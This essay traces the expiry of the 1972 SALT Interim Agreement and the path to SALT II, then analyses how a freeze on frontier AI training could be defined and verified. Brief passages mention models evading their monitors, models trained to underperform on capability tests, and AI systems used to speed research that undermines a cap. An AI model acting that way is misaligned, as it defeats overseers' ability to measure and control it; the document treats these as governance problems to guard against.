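Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute in Washington, reaches a similar view in *SALT I, Fifty Years On* (2019) but judges the agreement's long-run effects more favorably. He calls it "riddled with loopholes" and says its loose limits abetted the arms race, but he still considers it a historic accomplishment. He argues that the first step had to be partial because neither government would have trusted a more ambitious agreement in 1972. The talks produced shared definitions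 and monitoring arrangements that later negotiators used to make deep cuts.

Later treaties did keep the definitions and monitoring rules, but it is much harder to show that the cuts depended on the freeze. The cuts came about two decades later, after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had changed the aim of the talks from limits to reductions, and Krepon himself says that the collapse of the Soviet Union helped. By 1987, the American total had risen to 13,173 warheads and bombs, two-thirds more than in 1972. The two governments agreed to ban land-based missiles with MIRVs in the second START treaty, signed in 1993, but Russia abandoned that treaty after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

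## What happened when the five years ran out?

The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977 with no treaty ready to replace it. In the days before, each government announced that it would keep observing the limits while talks continued, provided the other did the same. Talks on a successor, SALT II, had begun in November 1972, but Carter and Brezhnev did not sign the treaty until June 1979.

### Equal ceilings

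Jackson's amendment had made another agreement with unequal ceilings almost politically impossible, so American negotiators needed equal ones. The Soviet Union still wanted compensation for American forward-based aircraft.

Ford and Brezhnev agreed near Vladivostok on 24 November 1974 on an outline that set one ceiling for missile launchers and heavy bombers combined. Their joint statement, *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), gives no figures, but NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* lists a total of 2,400 for each side, of which no more than 1,320 could have MIRVs. Given the forces Norris and Cochran list for the end of 1977, this total would have let the Americans add about 300 launchers and bombers and required the Soviets to retire about 160.

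Both leaders gave something up. Firmage and Henry point out in *Vladivostok and Beyond* that Brezhnev accepted a ceiling that left out American forward-based systems in Europe. Ford accepted that the Soviet Union would keep its 308 launchers for modern heavy missiles, while the United States had none.

The two leaders also planned for the new agreement to replace the freeze in October 1977 and last until the end of 1985. They saw "favourable prospects" of finishing it in 1975, nearly two years before the freeze was due to end.

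### Cruise missiles and the Backfire

Negotiators then made progress on verifying MIRVs, on new weapons and on missile payload, according to an official history republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). They could not agree on cruise missiles or on a new Soviet bomber that Americans called the Backfire.

The Soviet Union described the Backfire as a medium-range aircraft. American officials worried that it could reach the United States, especially if refuelled in the air, and considered counting it as a heavy bomber. Each Backfire would then have counted toward the Soviet ceiling of 2,400.

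The two sides had to agree on how far cruise missiles could fly, what could carry them and whether a bomber armed with them should count as a MIRVed weapon. Under one American offer described in a Ford Library paper, heavy bombers carrying cruise missiles with ranges of 600 to 2,500 kilometres would count towards the 1,320 MIRV limit, and submarines could not carry cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres.

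Ford's officials also considered signing everything else and leaving the two disputed weapons for later. Under the plan in the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, the negotiators would try to reach agreement on them before the Interim Agreement expired, and neither side would limit them in the meantime. This would have secured the Vladivostok ceilings but also left the United States free to develop cruise missiles, in which it was ahead. The Soviets wanted to ban cruise missiles at sea, but the American draft deleted their ban.

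Ford's officials weren't sure they could get an agreement through Congress anyway. They expected him to ask for a joint resolution, as Nixon had done, but another Ford Library paper questions whether Congress and the public would find "any realizable agreement acceptable". Ford left office in January 1977 without a new agreement.

### Carter's proposals of March 1977

Carter had a little over eight months before the freeze expired. He ordered a new review of American policy, and in March the Senate confirmed Paul Warnke as his chief negotiator by 58 votes to 40, according to Voteview. If those 40 senators also opposed a treaty, they would have more than enough votes to defeat it.

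At the end of March, Vance took proposals to Moscow that went well beyond the Vladivostok outline. The main one would have limited each side to 150 heavy missiles and 550 MIRVed ICBMs. The first limit would have cut the Soviet heavy-missile force by about half. The second was about 40 per cent below the 920 MIRVed ICBMs that American officials expected the Soviet Union to have if no special limit applied.

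The Soviets rejected the proposals. According to a Soviet record published by the National Security Archive, a Soviet diplomat had warned Vance that agreements would mean less if every new administration reopened its predecessor's work. The summary of the Moscow talks in the Wilson Center's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977) describes the same complaint, that Carter's plan went against the Vladivostok accords.

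Soviet officials later told Warnke that what they had disliked most was Carter's plan to allow all cruise missiles a range of up to 2,500 kilometres. They considered this a major step backwards, and they had a point, since Ford had been willing to ban submarine cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres.

The proposals were reasonable as arms control, because they addressed the MIRVed land-based missiles that the 1972 freeze had failed to limit, but they were a poor way to meet a deadline six months away. On 7 April Carter's advisers decided to describe SALT publicly as "a long-term process" and to avoid sounding too optimistic, according to the White House's *SALT and Other Arms Control Issues Addressed in Moscow* (1977).

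### Vance's idea of a second interim agreement

Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva from 18 to 20 May. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meetings describes Vance's new plan, which divided the work into three documents:

- an interim agreement lasting two years
- a treaty lasting until 1985
- a statement of principles for the next round of talks, SALT III.

Gromyko complained that "suddenly three documents had made their appearance" instead of the one treaty they had been discussing. He wanted everything in a single agreement lasting until 1985. By the last meeting, Vance had accepted the Soviet alternative to a new interim agreement, which was a short-term protocol attached to the treaty. Gromyko agreed to a treaty and a protocol but nothing more, although Vance kept talking about principles for SALT III.

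The protocol would last three years and cover weapons that the two sides could not agree to limit for longer, including cruise missiles and mobile ICBMs. It resembled the 1972 freeze in this respect, but as part of the treaty, it could not keep any limits in place while the treaty was unfinished. A separate interim agreement might have done so if the two governments had been willing to sign it first.

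Short-term limits also had little effect on weapons that were years from service. In late August, Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that a limit of 250 bombers with cruise missiles would mean nothing if it applied only during the protocol, because the United States would have "essentially zero" such bombers by the time the protocol ended.

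After the Geneva talks, American officials said that negotiators might not finish by October. According to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the United States and the Soviet Union were thought likely to extend the freeze.

### The options for 3 October

In early July, Carter's senior advisers discussed the expiry at a meeting of the Special Coordination Committee, a White House group that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, chaired. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* shows that they considered three courses:

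- **Seek an extension immediately.** Brzezinski wondered whether to raise it with the Soviets right away. If the Americans waited, he thought, the Soviets might build up pressure for some kind of deal in September.
- **Wait.** Vance did not want Congress to start debating the freeze and SALT in general. He preferred to consult it shortly before his next meeting with Gromyko, then planned for early September.
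- **Let the limits lapse.** Vance had already said in public that the administration was prepared either to extend the agreement or to let it expire, and that a good SALT II treaty mattered more.

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown pointed out that Congress would probably be away for all of August. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, worried that the Soviets might refuse an extension. The group decided to do nothing for the moment. The advisers treated the approaching expiry mainly as a problem that could weaken their own position, and according to the summary, nobody suggested using it to get concessions from the Soviet Union.

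Dobrynin removed one of their worries on 18 August. Vance (1977), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the White House*, reported that Dobrynin agreed that the Interim Agreement needed to be extended and that the best way to do it was through "informal parallel statements, or by an exchange of letters".

The Special Coordination Committee met the same day, and Carter approved its recommendation soon afterwards. In *Memorandum From President Carter to Vice President Mondale, Secretary of State Vance*, he chose parallel unilateral statements and told his officials to begin consulting Congress as soon as it returned.

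The memorandum does not give his reasons, but the July discussion suggests them. A formal extension would have required Congress to debate a bill that it could amend, as it had in 1972, and would have let the Soviets demand something in return. If the agreement lapsed, the Soviet Union would be free to start new silos during the negotiations. An exchange of letters would also have kept the limits, but it would have looked more like an international agreement that needed approval.

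### The two statements

Under Carter's memorandum, each government would state that it "will not take any action inconsistent with" the Interim Agreement, as long as the SALT II negotiations were under way and the other side also kept to the agreement.

The United States issued its statement on 23 September, ten days before the agreement expired and the same day Carter received Gromyko at the White House. According to NTI, the United States said it would continue to honour the agreement during the SALT II negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement on 25 September.

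The limits stayed the same, but the commitment was weaker. The Interim Agreement had required a government to give six months' notice and an explanation before withdrawing, but under the new arrangement either government could change its policy at any time. The new commitment also had no end date, so it could last as long as the two sides kept talking.

The United States did not use Smith's 1972 threat that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could justify leaving the ABM Treaty. Vance wanted the two governments to reaffirm the treaty in a joint statement. Brzezinski doubted that this was necessary or wise while SALT II was uncertain, but Carter wrote "ok" beside the proposal.

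### The dispute over section 33

The legal objection was that Carter was prolonging an arms limit without the treaty or law that section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act required. Congress had approved only a five-year agreement in 1972, so its approval no longer covered the limits after 3 October 1977. Congress knew about the problem beforehand. Robert Bell of the Congressional Research Service had completed a study, *Implications of extending the SALT I interim agreement* (1977), on 16 May. According to a library catalogue's summary, it examined whether an extension would be legal and whether Congress would have to approve it.

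The administration replied that it had only announced a policy, which it could change whenever it liked, and had not made an agreement. It argued that Section 33 applied to actions that "obligate" the United States to limit its weapons, and that a statement of intention did not do that.

Earlier presidents had taken similar steps. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) describes several "reciprocal unilateral measures", including a pause in nuclear testing under Eisenhower and matching announcements of military budget cuts under Kennedy and Johnson. The governments signed no agreements and did not ask their legislatures to approve the measures. Bunn had been the first general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Rhinelander had been legal adviser to the American delegation that negotiated the ABM Treaty.

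The Justice Department's 1972 opinion was a weaker precedent for Carter's extension, because its best argument was that Nixon was asking Congress for a vote. Carter was not asking for one, and could say only that he was working towards a treaty that would reach the Senate later.

Carter's position was sound on the wording of the law, since he could have ordered new silos the next day without breaking any commitment. It was weaker on the law's purpose, because Congress had wanted in 1961 to control bargains with other governments to limit weapons. In practice this was such a bargain. Vance and Dobrynin had discussed the form of the statements in advance, and each government made its restraint depend on the other's.

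Congress passed no law to extend the limits. It could still have funded more launchers, but the United States had no plans for new silos, and its first Trident submarine was years from service. The extension therefore blocked very little that Congress might have wanted to buy, and critics had a stronger complaint about presidential power than about any loss to American forces.

In November the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned Vance and Warnke in secret about the SALT II talks. According to the committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), Vance asked the senators to compare the emerging treaty with no agreement, as Kissinger had done with the freeze. He said the treaty would make the Soviets dismantle about 300 weapons while American programmes went ahead as planned. He admitted that the Soviet Union would probably still be able to threaten the Minuteman force eventually.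 Smith had wanted the fuller agreement to reduce that kind of threat.

### Did the deadline press anyone?

The strongest evidence that the deadline mattered is how much the two governments settled in late September. On 22 September Gromyko offered to limit MIRVed ICBMs to 820 if the Americans dropped their separate limit on MIRVed heavy missiles and counted each bomber with cruise missiles as one MIRVed weapon. According to the Office of the Historian's record, he also read out a statement on the Backfire bomber. He gave its radius of action as 2,200 kilometres and promised that the Soviet Union would not extend its range to reach the United States, including by refuelling it in flight, or increase its rate of production.

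Gromyko went further a few days later, on the evening of his speech to the UN General Assembly. He agreed to count every ICBM launcher at two bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed. The Americans had insisted on this because 120 of the launchers looked like those for the MIRVed SS-19 but held older SS-11s. He also offered to lower the overall ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250. Carter joked that Gromyko had been so generous that he now felt obliged to protect Soviet interests as well, according to the Office of the Historian's record of the meeting. Gromyko said the work had entered "the home stretch".

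The table compares that offer with earlier positions and with the final treaty. The 1979 total of 2,250 was to apply from 1981, after an initial limit of 2,400.

| | Vladivostok, 1974 | American position, May 1977 | Soviet offer, September 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 2,160 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,320 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,200 |
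| MIRVed ICBMs | No separate limit | No separate limit | 820 | 820 |

By the time the freeze expired, the two sides had agreed on one of these three numbers and were close on the others. *Unscheduled summit talks 'save S.A.L.T.'* (1977), published on 4 October in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, presented the White House meetings as having saved the talks.

The order of events makes it doubtful that the expiry caused the breakthrough. Dobrynin had agreed to an extension five weeks earlier, and both governments had announced it before Gromyko made his largest concessions. Gromyko was in the United States for the General Assembly, which explains the timing of the meetings at least as well as the expiry does. Since March, the Americans had also given up the deep cut they had sought in heavy missiles.

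The deadline helped organise the negotiations. Ford and Brezhnev chose October 1977 as the starting date for the new treaty, Ford's officials used it as a target, and Carter's advisers had to decide what to do about it. But neither government seems to have feared the end of the freeze enough to accept terms it disliked. Once they found an easy way to keep the limits, the date passed with little consequence.

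### The treaty of June 1979

After the agreement expired, the negotiators needed another 20 months to reach a new one. By July 1978 they had narrowed the main disputes to the Backfire bomber and new types of missile, according to a news report in Papers Past. The United States wanted to keep the option of deploying the MX, a planned mobile missile with several warheads. The Soviets had proposed that neither side introduce any new missile before 1985.

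The final treaty allowed each side one new type of light ICBM and limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry. It settled the old argument about silos by capping growth in their volume at 32 per cent, the increase that a 15 per cent wider diameter alone would produce. The ceilings did not cover the Backfire, but the Soviet Union stated unilaterally that it did not intend to give the aircraft intercontinental range. The protocol barred both sides from deploying mobile ICBMs, or land- or sea-based cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres.

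The ceilings were much less ambitious than the cuts Carter had sought in March 1977. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that the United States had about 2,150 weapons in the covered categories and so could add some, while the Soviet Union would have to remove about 300, partly by scrapping old bombers and rockets.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, six years and eight months after the freeze took effect. For the last 623 days of that period, the limits had depended on the two statements of September 1977. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would observe it and largely did for several years.

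## What would a freeze on frontier AI training have to count?

The 1972 negotiators counted launchers because satellites could monitor them. AI training involves nothing as easy to monitor. Most proposals for limiting training count the compute it uses, because every frontier training run needs a great deal of compute and a developer can estimate the total before starting.

### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

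Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. This is more ambitious than a temporary freeze, but a freeze could adopt its limits.

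The draft sorts training runs by total compute. The last column below is a rough calculation for 16 H100s running at half speed. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second.

| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about two weeks |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
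| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than four years |

Sixteen is also the largest number of H100s, or of other chips with the same total computing power, that anyone would be allowed to keep together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with 16 hidden chips could pass the monitoring threshold in two weeks but would need years to reach the threshold for the ban.

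*Article IV* of a related treaty text, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require governments to report each run in the middle band to an international agency for approval beforehand. The report would include all the training code and an estimate of the compute. If the agency did not answer within 30 days, the run could go ahead, though the agency could extend this deadline. It could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. A two-thirds vote of the executive council could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24.

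The same article sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of a model already trained on a large body of text. Without this limit, a developer could keep improving a model from before the freeze that was trained with perhaps a hundred times the compute now allowed. The rule would also have to add up the compute used in successive rounds of post-training, or a developer could run ten rounds, each just under the limit.

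Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues set the ban's compute threshold low. They list several models that had already passed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. The strongest models of 2026 are further above the threshold. Governments would let people keep using all of these models, but no developer could train a new one on that scale. The Interim Agreement was less strict, since it let both sides keep what they had and finish the silos they had begun.

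### Why compute rather than danger itself

A compute limit applies before a model exists. Some governments might prefer to test finished models for dangerous abilities and ban the ones that fail, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests can only find dangers somebody has thought to test for. Scher and colleagues consider it essential to act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models, which would require much more intrusive rules.

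The compute for a frontier training run is hard to hide, because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The European Union's AI Act already uses compute thresholds to decide which models get extra scrutiny, so regulators have some experience using compute as a measure.

It is still a less clearly defined unit than a launcher. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, at least twice as fast, with 8-bit ones, so a treaty would have to specify how to count each. Speed is a more serious problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals for closer scrutiny of clusters that can perform 10^20 operations a second, about as many as 100,000 H100s. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^24 limit in less than three hours, whereas American satellites had months to notice a new silo.

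### Algorithmic efficiency as the counterpart of MIRVs

MIRVs let both superpowers multiply their warheads without adding launchers. Similarly, better training methods and data raise algorithmic efficiency, so an AI developer needs less compute each year to reach the same capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and then related each model's place on it to its training compute:

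C = k × ln(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is the capability score, F is the training compute in FLOP, k measures how much the score rises as compute grows, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models of one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, ln(F) has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

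At that rate, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP allows more capable models every year. The middle column below shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start of the freeze to match a run at the cap. The right-hand column shows how far the cap would have to fall to hold capability steady.

| Years into the freeze | Worth of a fixed 10^24 cap | Cap that holds capability steady |
|---|---|---|
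| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7.7 × 10^20 |
| 5 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

About 31 months into a five-year freeze like the one of 1972, roughly halfway through, developers could stay under the fixed cap and still train a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP at the start.

Lowering the cap to compensate soon reaches a practical limit. By the same 31-month mark, the cap would fall to 10^22, below which the Scher draft requires no monitoring. By the end of the fifth year, a single H100 could complete a banned run in about three days. Scher and colleagues make the same argument and warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They use an older estimate of threefold gains a year, at which the cap would take a little over four years to fall to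 10^22.

A fixed cap would limit progress more than the 7.8 × 10^27 figure suggests, because capability rises only with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute held constant, the gain would be about 0.3 units a year. A cap of 10^24 would also start well behind the frontier. If today's best models took about 10^26 FLOP, cutting compute a hundredfold lowers capability by 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77 units. Five years of better methods would then add about 1.5 units, leaving the best new models some 0.7 units above today's frontier. Without a cap, the old trend would have added 2.75. On these numbers, the cap would prevent about three-quarters of the progress, and most of the growth beyond today's level would come in the second half of the term.

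### How far to trust the calculation

Sixfold is the middle of a very wide range. Allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues' estimates run from no gain to fiftyfold a year. They estimated four- and fivefold yearly gains from two generations of Llama models but twentyfold from Llama 3.1, and they could not explain the difference. When they looked only at the models with the best methods for their size, whether or not these were the most capable, they got about ninefold. At fiftyfold, a model trained at a cap of 10^24 would match today's 10^26 models in 14 months.

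Their data end in 2025, and more recent evidence suggests that methods are now improving faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers at METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss also falls when developers use more compute, so it is not a direct measure of efficiency. Progress on broader measures of capability had not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

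On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders had assumed much higher totals. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. His colleague Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers since June, even though McCandlish expected the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of its rivals'.

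backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more. He supposed that the first version of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods had since become three times as efficient. A developer would then still need about 10^26 to match it. If he is right, the frontier is about a hundred times above the Scher draft's ban, and the disclosure does more damage to looser caps. A freeze "at current levels" of 10^26 would hardly have constrained most of Anthropic's releases in 2026.

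The calculation also assumes that a better method helps small runs as much as large ones. Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to check this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods help more as runs grow. In an example with invented numbers, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If that pattern is common, past gains partly reflect the growth of training runs, and developers confined to 10^24 would improve more slowly than sixfold. The right-hand column of the table would then fall too fast, because methods discovered on large runs would lose much of their benefit at 10^20. But developers have so far looked for methods that suit ever larger runs. Under a cap they would look for ones that suit 10^24, and nobody knows how many they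 would find.

A cap might slow the research itself. Developers could no longer check whether a promising method works at 10^26, and investors might pay for less research if it could not lead to much larger models. But a limit on each run does not reduce the total supply of compute. Ten thousand chips could spend 100 days on 86 runs at the cap instead of one run of 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers would have more compute for experiments than before, and better methods would be the main way left to beat a competitor. A similar incentive led both superpowers to improve their missiles when they could not add more.

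Sixfold a year is a reasonable guess for the first two years of a freeze but a poor one for the fifth. Negotiators who wanted a fixed number would do better to plan for a range of perhaps three- to ninefold a year. At those rates, a training run under a 10^24 cap would match today's 10^26 runs after about two to four years.

### Routes that training compute misses

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It has produced large gains with little change in pretraining loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As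 Measure of Intelligence*, also reads OpenAI's data as showing that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

These figures are strong evidence against a limit on pretraining loss, which would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. They matter less to a training cap that counts every stage, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, and backslashN reports that Anthropic's figure of 10^26 includes it. But even a small amount of post-training may add a lot of capability. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. If they are right, the limit on post-training is at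 least as important as the better-known limit of 10^24, and setting it at 10^23 may be too high.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on answers written by a stronger one, is harder to count. The small model's training compute can stay under the cap no matter how much compute the large model uses to write the answers. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute used in the final training run is a misleading measure of the total behind them. Strong models from before the freeze would still be in use, so developers could distill from them from the first day unless the rules covered data written by AI.

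A developer can also use more compute during inference, when a model is answering questions. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced with o1 do this by working through a problem at length before replying. A limit on training would not restrict this use of compute. Scher and colleagues admit that inference may weaken their plan. They say that an agreement adopted soon would probably be enough, but that delay could change this.

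AI systems can use that inference to do AI research. McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if training runs do not get much larger. If so, a training cap would allow developers to keep running the systems best able to undermine it. The Soviet Union needed years to develop MIRVs, while a developer under a training cap could put thousands of copies of an existing model to work on more efficient methods. This is the strongest reason to think that gains could come faster during a freeze than before it.

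### Counting chips or their use

Chips are the closest physical equivalent to missile launchers, and inspectors could count them, which the talks on verification would cover. But the same chips train new models and serve customers with old ones, so a limit on their number would restrict hospitals and software companies as well as AI developers. The Scher draft limits where people may keep chips rather than how many may exist. Any count would also need regular revision as newer chips do the work of several old ones, which is why the draft measures chips in "H100-equivalents".

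The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes regulating what developers do with their chips. Its proposals are for American law, but the group thinks they could later be the basis for an international agreement. The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. A milder version would require them to use perhaps 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving about 5 per cent for making models more capable.

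In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) worked out a version based on a single ceiling. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research cuts this to 19 per cent. They estimate that a 15 per cent ceiling from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. They do not think a year would be enough and would use it to arrange something more durable, much as the Interim Agreement was meant to allow time for a lasting treaty.

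This approach covers the experiments behind more efficient methods, which a limit on single runs does not. It also covers AI-run research, at least when the AI runs on the company's own chips. But somebody has to decide what each job is for. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they concede that many cases are borderline. Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the proposal's own website, that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent to make models more capable might be using 21 per cent.

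### Restricting research

The Scher draft would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It justifies the ban partly by the steady yearly gains in efficiency and partly by the risk of sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, about two years' normal progress. Researchers might also discover an approach unlike present methods that needs very little compute, and a training cap would then be almost useless.

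A research ban would stop an improvement before anyone could use it, as a ban on MIRV flight tests could have done in 1969. But American sensors could detect a missile test from outside the Soviet Union, while an experiment on a new training method may need only a few chips and looks like any other computing job. Scher and colleagues would therefore have governments interview researchers and protect those who report violations. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview many of them.

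Their best idea for checking compliance is a list of approved methods. Developers could use only listed methods in monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden research. The list would also keep new discoveries out of legal models, which makes the sixfold calculation less worrying, but it would not stop a secret project from using those discoveries.

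Restricting research has considerable drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues themselves call it "normally a bad idea". Much work on making AI safe also makes it more useful, so a broad ban could stop research the freeze was meant to allow. The AI Futures Project suggests publishing the results and most of the code from protected safety research. A company that used the time to improve its models would have to share those improvements with its competitors. That might work well among American firms, but between the United States and China, publication would also spread the methods that make a training cap less effective.

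### Measuring capability

Capability is closer to what governments fear, and a limit on it would not go out of date when methods improved. Kaplan (2026) wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Faisal reports that Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside each company would check the results.

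Every such measure needs a finished or nearly finished model, and developers can influence the result. In a deliberately silly example, Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its pretraining loss would be infinitely high, so it would comply with any rule that set a minimum loss. A developer could similarly train a model to do badly on capability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually discover this by training the model further on the tested tasks, but they would need access to the model itself. Dangerous capability would be much harder to define than a "heavy" missile, which was a matter of physical size, and American and Soviet officials could not agree on that definition in 1972 and did not settle it until SALT II.

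The AI Futures Project's preferred option would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below a ceiling such as 1 per cent a month. Unlike a compute limit, this would reward a company for choosing a safer design. The group acknowledges that companies would press the assessors to lower their estimates and that a hostile government could abuse those estimates. Rival governments would have even less reason to accept each other's estimates.

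Another of the group's proposals, which would be easier to write into a treaty, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A date is easier to establish than a capability, although auditors would still have to decide which uses counted as research. A training cap alone would not restrict the use of existing models for AI research, and this seems to be the gap most likely to widen.

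For a first agreement between rivals, training compute is still the best main limit, because both sides can define it in advance and connect it to physical chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using capability tests to adjust it. Regulators would lower the cap when a model reaches a known score with less compute than before. This would replace the sixfold guess with measurements, and mistakes in any one test would do less harm than if the test itself were the limit. The two governments would have to agree on the adjustment procedure at the start, because a side gaining from better methods would have little reason to accept a lower cap later.

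Lowering the cap does not remove the methods people have already discovered. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused improvements build up under a limit, and that a company or country that stole them or left the agreement could then advance very quickly. Limiting the compute available for research would slow this buildup, but auditors would need to see far more of each company's work than they would to count its largest training runs.

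## Could the United States and China accept and verify such a freeze?

Neither government has said it is negotiating a cap on AI training, and each would have reasons to refuse one today. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable forces, and each could count the other's silos by satellite. China is now behind the United States in AI models, and a training run at the limit in the Scher draft would need no more electricity than a large supermarket.

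### The country that is behind

The Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and agreed to one in 1971, after it had passed the United States in launchers. China is closer to the Soviet position of 1964, although the gap is much smaller. Its best models trail the best American ones by about seven months. On Ho and colleagues' figures, that lag equals about 0.32 units of capability, which a developer would gain by using nearly seven times the compute.

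The level of the cap would decide who gains from it. Suppose the best American models took 10^26 FLOP to train, developers in both countries have equally good methods, and those methods improve sixfold a year. Under a fixed cap of 10^24, new Chinese models would pass China's current best after about 18 months and match today's best American models after about 31. The United States would have lost its lead by then, because it could not have trained anything better under the same cap. Under a cap that fell each year to hold capability steady, nobody could train a better model than those already in use, and China would stay second for the whole term. China would therefore have the most reason to reject the falling cap, which would do the most to limit dangerous capabilities.

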